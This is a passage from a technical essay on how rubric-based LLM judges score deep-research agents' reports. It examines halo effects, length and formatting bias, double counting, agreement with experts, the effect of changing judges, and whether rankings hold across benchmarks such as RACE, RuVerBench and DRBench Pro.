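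Weights may still matter to a reader, because the test used the judge model's weights and general expert opinion, not a particular reader's needs. Reports A and B also show what can happen when two reports have different strengths, and a buyer is more likely to face that choice when comparing two good agents than when comparing a good agent with a bad one.

### Why the scores rise together

The simplest explanation for the high correlations is that some systems are better at almost everything, in which case the correlations are accurate. An agent that finds more good sources can cover more topics and compare more evidence. If it runs on a stronger model, it will probably also follow instructions better and write more clearly.

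The definitions also overlap. For the remote-work request, one of RACE's coverage items is about wider economic and social consequences, and its depth criterion rewards analysis of impacts. A single passage on how empty offices affect public transport could earn points under both.

A third possibility is that the judge forms one overall impression and lets it influence every mark, which researchers who study exam marking call the halo effect. If a report looks impressive, the judge may mark its coverage, reasoning and style generously without assessing each one. RACE seems open to this because the judge receives the items for all four criteria in a single list.

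Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for the halo effect in essay marking. Twelve judge models each scored 977 Portuguese-language essays from a collection based on Brazil's national school-leaving exam, giving separate marks for five writing skills. For each judge, the raw correlations among these marks averaged between 0.48 and 0.79. Sunkavalli points out that these figures don't demonstrate a halo, because students who are good at one writing skill are often good at the others. The same reasoning applies to RACE's 0.99.

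To separate the two explanations, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to estimate the mark each essay should get for each skill, given the essay's overall quality, the judge's strictness and the skill's difficulty. The study then checked whether the differences between the actual and estimated marks rose and fell together across skills. If a judge marks one essay higher than expected for grammar, argument and structure alike, that suggests a halo effect.

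The average correlation among the leftovers was 0.26. This appeared higher than for trained human markers, but the humans had marked different essays on a different scale. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges mark two sets of English essays that humans had already scored on the same scale:

| Essay set | Judge models, range | Judge models, median | Two human markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
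| 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human marker on either set. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that judge models have a stronger halo effect than trained people, but leaves the question open, partly because the second comparison was added after the first result was known.

In another experiment, six cheaper judges marked each skill in a separate request. The median correlation among the leftovers fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a drop for five of the six judges. This suggests that marking all the skills in one request creates part of the agreement between criteria. The test was exploratory and used student essays, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a 30-page research report.

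Judging each criterion in a separate request doesn't make the criteria independent. DRACO's judge gives a separate verdict on each item, but scores on its criteria are still very highly correlated. The judge may be forming the same impression each time it reads the report, but real differences between the systems are at least as likely to explain the correlations.

A related problem is that judge models can base their choices on features outside the rubric. *DeepResearch RewardBench* asked three judge models which was better among reports that existing rubrics had already ranked. It then classified 52 wrong judgments from 20 hand-picked difficult cases. In 63.5% of these judgments, the judge had done this.

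One case compared two reports on training small language models. A third of the rubric's points were for explaining why distillation (learning from a larger model's output) works better than reinforcement learning. The rubric ranked the report that explained this above the one that didn't. All three judges still preferred the report without the explanation, at least partly for its recent references and specific test results.

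The 63.5% figure is a share of the errors in difficult cases, not of all judgments. The judges apparently didn't receive the rubric, so the figure shows that models often judge reports by their own criteria. It is weak evidence that a judge given a clear list of items would ignore them, and it doesn't measure whether one impression affects several marks.

Real differences in ability probably explain most of the correlation between RACE's criteria. The essay experiment makes some halo effect plausible, but nobody has separated the two effects for research reports. A fairly direct test would be to score the same reports twice, once with RACE's usual combined list of criteria and once with a separate request for each criterion.

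### Length and formatting

Length can raise several scores at once, such as those for coverage, depth and effective citations. If the total counts those scores separately, the agent gets credit for length in each one.

Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for the modest correlation between length and score in their benchmark. Longer reports may contain more of what the items require, or judges may favour length even when answering specific questions. They suggest testing this by changing a report's length while keeping its information the same. *RubricAtlas* did roughly this in its padding test and found no detectable gain in score, which supports the first explanation for that benchmark's narrow yes-or-no checks. Length may have more influence on a judge who gives an overall opinion.

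Formatting can mislead a judge in a similar way. Four of the 52 errors in *DeepResearch RewardBench* came from a preference for length, structure or visual formatting. One pair of reports explained Streamable HTTP, a way for AI systems to exchange data with external tools. The report the rubric ranked higher was short and cited the official specification. The other was more than four times as long, with diagrams, code and performance figures from a single blog. DeepSeek-V3 preferred the longer one and gave its diagrams, code and clearer headings as reasons.

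Precise numbers can have the same effect. In another pair, one report had 40 real references. The other had none but mentioned a "60.82% power reduction" and a 2025 journal article. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the second report for being specific, even though its output included a caveat that the citations might not be real. If a judge like this also scores depth and source quality, one invented figure could raise both scores.

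These biases vary by judge and by task. When a language model classified all the errors instead of the 52 difficult ones, DeepSeek-V3 accounted for about 80% of the errors caused by length or structure. Using another judge might therefore reduce those errors, but errors from judging outside the rubric were about equally common in all three judges.

### Checking for double counting

Two criteria can overlap without causing a problem. If a report on commercial property leaves out rents, its coverage is incomplete and its analysis probably suffers too, so it may deserve to lose points for both. Double counting becomes a problem when the report loses more points in total than the evaluator intended.

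The most direct test for double counting is to introduce one fault and see how many scores change. A hypothetical report scored with *DR. BENCH* might earn 0.8 on both quality checklists and 0.8 for each of the five core terms, with no off-topic terms and no source bonus. Missing core terms carry 70% of the weight in the focus penalty, so the report's topical focus is 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86 and its total is 0.8 × 0.86, or 68.8 out of 100.

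The writer now deletes a section. This lowers the task checklist from 0.8 to 0.7 and removes one core term completely:

| | Quality | Topical focus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 0.80 | 0.860 | 68.8 |
| Section missing, counted only in the checklist | 0.75 | 0.860 | 64.5 |
| Section missing, counted in both places | 0.75 | 0.748 | 56.1 |

The same omission lowers the score by 4.3 points if it counts once and by 12.7 if it counts twice. The general checklist also has items on coverage, so the real loss could be larger. An evaluator may decide that a missing section deserves a 12.7-point loss, but should do so deliberately.

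It also helps to group all the items by what they measure, rather than by heading, and add up the weights in each group. This would reveal, for example, that DREAM's writing score includes depth items. Adding a separate depth criterion to that score would reward analysis twice.

With enough scored reports, the evaluator can calculate correlations between the criteria. These correlations are more informative when they come from individual reports on the same task, by agents of similar quality, than from averages for very different agents. When two criteria almost always give the same result, reading the few reports on which they differ will show whether they measure separate things. If they don't, the evaluator can merge them or split one weight between them.

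To check for a halo effect, the evaluator can rescore a sample with a separate request for each criterion. If the scores for different criteria differ more than before, the combined request was probably blending them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that separate requests greatly increase the number of calls but raise the cost by much less.

Adding a second judge is a weaker check, because different judges often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with Jev, a model that chooses between fixed answers without writing an explanation. Where Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The study used essays, chatbot replies and other fairly short texts, but two judges who agree about a long report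 could also share a bias.

A total is worth recalculating with a few reasonable sets of weights before anyone relies on it. If the same report wins every time, the exact weights don't matter. If the winner changes, as it does with A and B, the separate scores are more useful than the total.

Some faults shouldn't be averaged with other scores. Clear headings and wide coverage, for example, shouldn't make up for recommending a dangerous dose of medicine. The evaluator can set minimum scores for the criteria that cover these faults, reject any report that falls below them, and use the weighted total only to compare the rest.

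## Checking the scores against people, other judges and other benchmarks

Benchmark designers usually test their scores by asking experts to read some of the same reports. They take two reports on the same task, note which one an expert preferred, and check whether the benchmark gave that report the higher score. The agreement rate is the share of pairs where the benchmark and the expert favor the same report. A coin toss would match the expert about half the time, so an agreement rate of 60% is only about 10 percentage points better than chance.

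### How often RACE agrees with experts

Du and colleagues tested RACE against the expert scores they also used to check its weights. Agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI wrote reports for DeepResearch Bench's 50 Chinese tasks, and three experts scored each report. More than 70 experts took part, each on at most three tasks, and the reading took 225 hours in total.

| Comparison | Agreement on the better report |
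|---|---|
| RACE with experts | 71.33% |
| RACE without a reference report, with experts | 66.56% |
| A plain request for a score, with experts | 58.89% |
| Experts with each other | 68.44% |

RACE agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other, but this is less impressive than it seems, because a judge can beat the experts' own agreement rate by picking the report most of them prefer. If two experts prefer report A and the third prefers report B, only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three experts.

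If ties are rare, an agreement rate of 68.44% means that all three experts preferred the same report in about 53% of cases. A judge that always sided with the majority would then reach about 84%. RACE's 71.33% is a little over 60% of the way from a coin toss to that ceiling. (This assumes that Du and colleagues compared RACE with each expert separately. Their formula uses the experts' average, which would give 300 comparisons, but a figure such as 66.56% is impossible with 300 and fits 900.)

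Removing the reference report lowered RACE's agreement by 4.8 points, or about 43 of the 900 comparisons. Removing the weights or the task-specific items lowered it less, so the reference seems to be the most useful part of the design. It also makes the judge sensitive to the order of the two reports. When Du and colleagues swapped them, agreement fell to 69.56%.

Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 99.54% between RACE's scores and the experts' scores. This figure is much less informative because it compares only four averages from RACE with four from the experts, one for each agent. Google's and OpenAI's agents also scored well ahead of the other two, so the correlation, calculated with RACE's published overall scores, would still be about 84% if the experts had swapped first place with second and third with fourth. Even the plain request for a score, which agreed with experts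 on fewer than 59% of pairs, had a correlation of 98.89%.

On individual tasks, the correlation averaged about 60%, excluding 13 of the 50 tasks because the experts' scores on them were too inconsistent to tell the reports apart reliably. RACE therefore looks reasonably good at ranking clearly different agents over many tasks, but it is much less reliable for judging which of two reports is better. The study provides no direct evidence about the English half of the benchmark.

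### What a preference can validate

Hwang and colleagues examined this kind of test more closely, using ScholarQA-CS2, whose total score combines answer recall, answer relevance and two citation measures. Five experts, four of them with PhDs, read three reports at a time and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. The study covered 200 questions, six systems and 600 pairs of reports, and two experts judged each pair.

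The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs, and the benchmark's verdicts matched theirs on 51.6%. Ties explain part of the difference from RACE's results, because a pair counts as a disagreement if one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Hwang and colleagues write that giving such pairs half credit raises the experts' agreement to 82.9%. But half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%, so they probably gave full credit. If so, the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

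The choice of systems matters even more:

| Systems in the comparison | Experts with each other | Benchmark with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Two of very different quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Three of very different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |

With the same benchmark and the same pool of experts, the agreement rate can be 43% or 84%, depending on which systems the designer includes. Easy comparisons probably raised RACE's 71% too, since two of its four agents were clearly better than the others. A buyer choosing between two leading products needs evidence like that in the bottom row, which benchmark papers rarely provide.

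The benchmark agreed with the experts more when ranking the six systems (a correlation of 0.40) than when predicting preferences between individual reports (0.25), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Much of the disagreement came from Elicit, a research assistant that the benchmark ranked second and the experts fifth. Without Elicit, the correlation for systems rises to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues had put all the reports into one format, which may have made Elicit's harder to follow. But they excluded Elicit only after seeing the disagreement, so 0.70 is probably too optimistic.

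Overall preferences are a poor test of the score for a single criterion. An expert may prefer a report that covers less because its citations are better, so even an accurate coverage score would not match that preference. Hwang and colleagues therefore also asked experts to judge each criterion. The experts flagged irrelevant passages, rated coverage on a five-point scale and checked five to eight important claims against their sources.

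The experts did this for 20 questions close to their own field and for 25 they had written on subjects they knew very well. The table shows how often the benchmark's score for each criterion matched the experts' overall preference, and how often it matched their judgment of that criterion.

| Benchmark score | Nearby field: overall preference | Nearby field: same criterion | Own question: overall preference | Own question: same criterion |
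|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The answer recall score agreed with the experts' judgments of coverage about 60% of the time in both groups, but with their overall preferences only 25% of the time. Overall preferences alone would therefore make the score look almost worthless. The samples are small (60 and 75 pairs), so differences of a few points mean little, but a gap this large in both groups is hard to attribute to chance.

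Citation precision hardly changed, partly because the experts and the judge model had chosen different claims to check. In a follow-up, 15 researchers assessed 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. They agreed with it 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether a particular citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers thought lacked full support. Citation scores from benchmarks with a similar judge are probably somewhat too high.

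The benchmark's total score matched the experts' overall preference on 65.0% of pairs for questions in a nearby field, but on only 57.3% for the experts' own questions. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a judge model resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. That is plausible, but the two tests also used different questions, and a different system replaced Elicit.

The experts also wanted different things. One expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. Some of the disagreement is therefore a difference in taste that better instructions wouldn't remove. Hwang and colleagues recommend specialists for criteria that need deep knowledge and people from a nearby field for benchmarks that simulate ordinary users. A company testing a scheme for its own use can ask the people who will read the reports.

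LiveResearchBench's agreement figures of 82% to 100% aren't comparable with these results. People mostly reviewed what judge models had already produced, and accepting a plausible verdict is easier than reaching the same one independently.

### What happens when the judge changes

Agreement between judge models is easier to measure than agreement with people, but one can rise while the other falls. Han and colleagues measured both for their five judge models as they added the parts of the DEER method one at a time.

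| What the judge received | Agreement with experts on pairs | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 68% | 0.46 |
| Plus the quality dimensions | 77% | 0.32 |
| Plus detailed items | 76% | 0.33 |
| Plus a specialist's notes on the task | 84% | 0.55 |

The last column uses Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Splitting quality into dimensions made the judges agree less with each other but more with the experts, so a designer who measured only agreement among judges would have dropped the dimensions. The judges may have shared a first impression that was partly wrong, and scoring separate dimensions may have made each of them look more closely.

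The specialist's notes improved both figures. Averaging also helped. With the dimensions alone, the estimated reliability rose from 0.37 for one judge's score to 0.75 for the average of all five.

Switching to an equally accurate judge can also change the scores. Suppose a report meets 50 of 100 rubric items. A lenient judge correctly passes 49 of those 50 and wrongly passes 7 of the others, so it awards 56 points. A strict judge correctly passes 43 and wrongly passes 1, so it awards 44. Both judges are right about 92 items, but their scores differ by 12 points.

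In 2025, Du and colleagues tried four judge models in RACE. The models' agreement with experts varied little, from 68.11% for OpenAI's o3 to 71.33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their cost ranged from $0.04 to $0.47 per task. The cheapest, o4-mini, had 70.89% agreement. Scores from different judges still can't be compared directly, even when the judges agree with experts about equally often, so the benchmark's maintainers kept separate leaderboards when they changed judges in 2026.

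In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show how much a change of judge can matter by rescoring three agents on ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions about AI research and 931 weighted yes-or-no items. A report's score is the weighted share of items it passes. The last column comes from the benchmark's original evaluation.

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Claude Sonnet 3.5 as judge |
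|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.693 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.703 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.441 |

Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge raised the score of OpenAI's agent by 0.151, about twice the gap between OpenAI's and Google's agents under Claude. Comparing agents scored by different judges could therefore easily put them in the wrong order.

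Both newer judges ranked Google's agent first, but the evidence for its lead was stronger with Claude as judge than with Gemini. If the two agents were equally good, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed would be 0.3% with Claude and 21.9% with Gemini. A developer using the usual 5% threshold would therefore announce a clear winner with Claude as judge, but a tie with Gemini.

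Google's agent led with both judges, by 0.072 with Claude and by 0.039 with Google's judge. Because the lead was smaller with Google's judge, the results show no sign that it favoured Google's agent. In the original evaluation, OpenAI's agent was ahead by 0.010, which is small enough to be noise.

The two newer judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of items. They disagreed on 27.9% of the items about critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15% of those that asked for lists or depth. Hwang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reran their benchmark with six judges. Agreement with the experts' preferences ranged from 51.5% to 57.1% for the total score and from 24.3% to 40.5% for answer relevance. Changing the judge therefore seems to affect individual criteria more than the total.

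### Which checks judges get right

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark for finding out which rubric items judges get wrong. Its deep research part pairs 1,615 items from ResearcherBench, ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II with finished reports. Two groups of people independently decided whether the report met each item, then rechecked the cases where they disagreed.

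The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passes the judge recognised and the share of failures it recognised. A judge that passed everything would score 50%.

| Judge model | Format | Numbers | Logic | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.6% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.6% | 91.9% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.1% | 93.3% | 86.4% | 91.0% |
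| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7% | 90.6% | 83.9% | 86.3% |

People averaged 94.5% when scored against the final labels, so the best judge was about as accurate as people. Most models did best on format, where the evidence is easy to see, and worse on logic and facts. But a high score for logic shows only that the judge can tell whether a report contains the reasoning that an item specifies. Peng and colleagues had removed items that were subjective, combined several conditions or needed outside information that was missing. Judges would probably do worse on a vague item, such as whether an argument is convincing.

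The judges erred mainly by being too lenient, such as by accepting partial answers, or too strict, such as by adding requirements that the item didn't contain. GPT-5.4 and Gemini tended to be lenient on research reports, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting.

The three models shared only 16.1% of their errors on average. If this figure is the number of errors both judges in a pair made, divided by the number at least one made, independent errors at these rates would give an overlap of about 4%. A second judge from another company should catch many of the first judge's mistakes, but both will still be wrong together more often than if their errors were independent. Asking the same judge three to five times and taking the majority verdict brought only modest gains on research reports, since repetition can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

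Judges do much worse when they compare whole documents. In LongJudgeBench, the collection that includes RealDeepResearch, Chen and colleagues compared judges with experts on several kinds of long text. The table shows averages across eight judge setups from seven models.

| What the experts judged | Agreement without a rubric | Agreement with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of plain-text research reports | 55% | 71% |
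| Structure of scientific surveys | 55% | 62% |
| Content of scientific surveys | 58% | 49% |
| Insight in medical reviews | 52% | 48% |

Rubrics helped judges assess overall quality and structure but not content or insight. The reason isn't clear from the results. The rubrics for content and insight may have been worse, or they may have directed judges to points that mattered less to the experts. Agreement with experts also varied greatly between judges. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with experts on 78% of comparisons of survey content, and GPT-5.2 on 33%.

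Some of these judgments depended on the order of the documents. Chen and colleagues showed the judges each pair of medical reviews twice, reversing the order the second time. GPT-5.2 chose the review in the same position both times in 56% of cases, and even the judge least affected by order did so in 21%. A designer who shows each pair in only one order wouldn't notice this.

Long reports can also mislead a judge by covering topics related to the question instead of answering it. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The report had about 12,000 tokens on software and general methods but only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87.

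The gap between over 90% accuracy on specific items and near-chance agreement on insight comes partly from the questions, since people also find the specific ones easier. The two groups who labelled RuVerBench agreed on 90.4% of items, including those about coding, whereas experts agreed on only 55% to 68% of preferences between reports. A benchmark designer can therefore raise agreement by asking narrower questions, but it is harder to show that those questions together measure what a reader values.

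### Whether the order holds on other benchmarks

An agent may lead on one benchmark because of a strength that other benchmarks don't measure, so it helps to check whether it leads on those too. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* compares the team's agent with the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents on three public benchmarks and one of the team's own.

| Benchmark | LongCat | Best of the other three | Difference |
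|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 55.25 | 54.95 | +0.30 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 51.35 | 48.18 | +3.17 |
| ResearchRubrics | 79.83 | 74.21 | +5.62 |
| LongCat's own benchmark | 76.04 | 76.59 | −0.55 |

The same agent ranks first on all three public benchmarks, although their items come from different kinds of source. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged ResearchRubrics and GPT-5.5 judged the other two, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge. On the team's own benchmark, ChatGPT's agent narrowly beats it. Claude's agent is third and Gemini's fourth on both DeepResearch Bench and the team's own benchmark.

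The evidence that LongCat's agent is better than ChatGPT's is fairly weak. On DeepResearch Bench, its lead of 0.30 means it earned only about 1% more points relative to the reference reports, and another run could easily reverse that. Its leads on the other two public benchmarks are larger, but the team also used tasks from those benchmarks to test its editing method, which may have helped the agent there, even if unintentionally.

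The agents' order varies less across benchmarks than the gaps between their scores. Gemini's agent trails the leader by 5 points on DeepResearch Bench and by 34 on LongCat's own benchmark. RACE compresses differences, and the two benchmarks use different tasks and criteria, so neither gap shows how much worse Gemini's reports are in general. Rankings on individual criteria vary more than overall rankings. On presentation, for example, Gemini's agent ranged from second place to last place.

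DRBench Pro provides a second check by measuring breadth and depth of coverage separately. Huang and colleagues start from a Wikipedia article and follow its links to build a tree of related subjects, with each link becoming a rubric item. Breadth is how many main branches a report covers, and depth is how far it follows the chains within them. Depth in this sense is closer to detailed coverage than to analysis. The benchmark has 144 tasks, and its judge's verdicts match human labels well, scoring 0.893 out of a perfect 1.

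| Agent | Overall coverage | Rank for breadth, of 16 | Rank for depth, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with its own search | 57.04 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4.5 with its own search | 50.98 | 2 | 5 |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.45 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max in a shared research program | 47.94 | 3 | 6 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.06 | 11 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8 Max with its own search | 36.53 | 14 | 12 |

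Claude Opus 5 leads on both depth and breadth, so its first place doesn't depend on how Huang and colleagues combine the two. Perplexity's agent is third for depth but 11th for breadth, so a benchmark that rewarded only one of these could make it look like a leading product or a mediocre one, even with the same reports and judge.

Claude also leads OpenAI's agents here, whereas ChatGPT's agent is ahead of Claude's on DeepResearch Bench. These results don't necessarily conflict, because DRBench Pro tested Claude Opus 5 with ordinary web search, while the LongCat team tested Claude's dedicated research agent.

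Qwen3.8 Max scored 11.4 points higher in the shared program than with its own search, a difference larger than the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Part of the gain may come from the shared program searching only a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which is also the source of the rubric items. To compare rankings from two leaderboards, a reader needs to know the model version, the search tools and the test date as well as the product's name.
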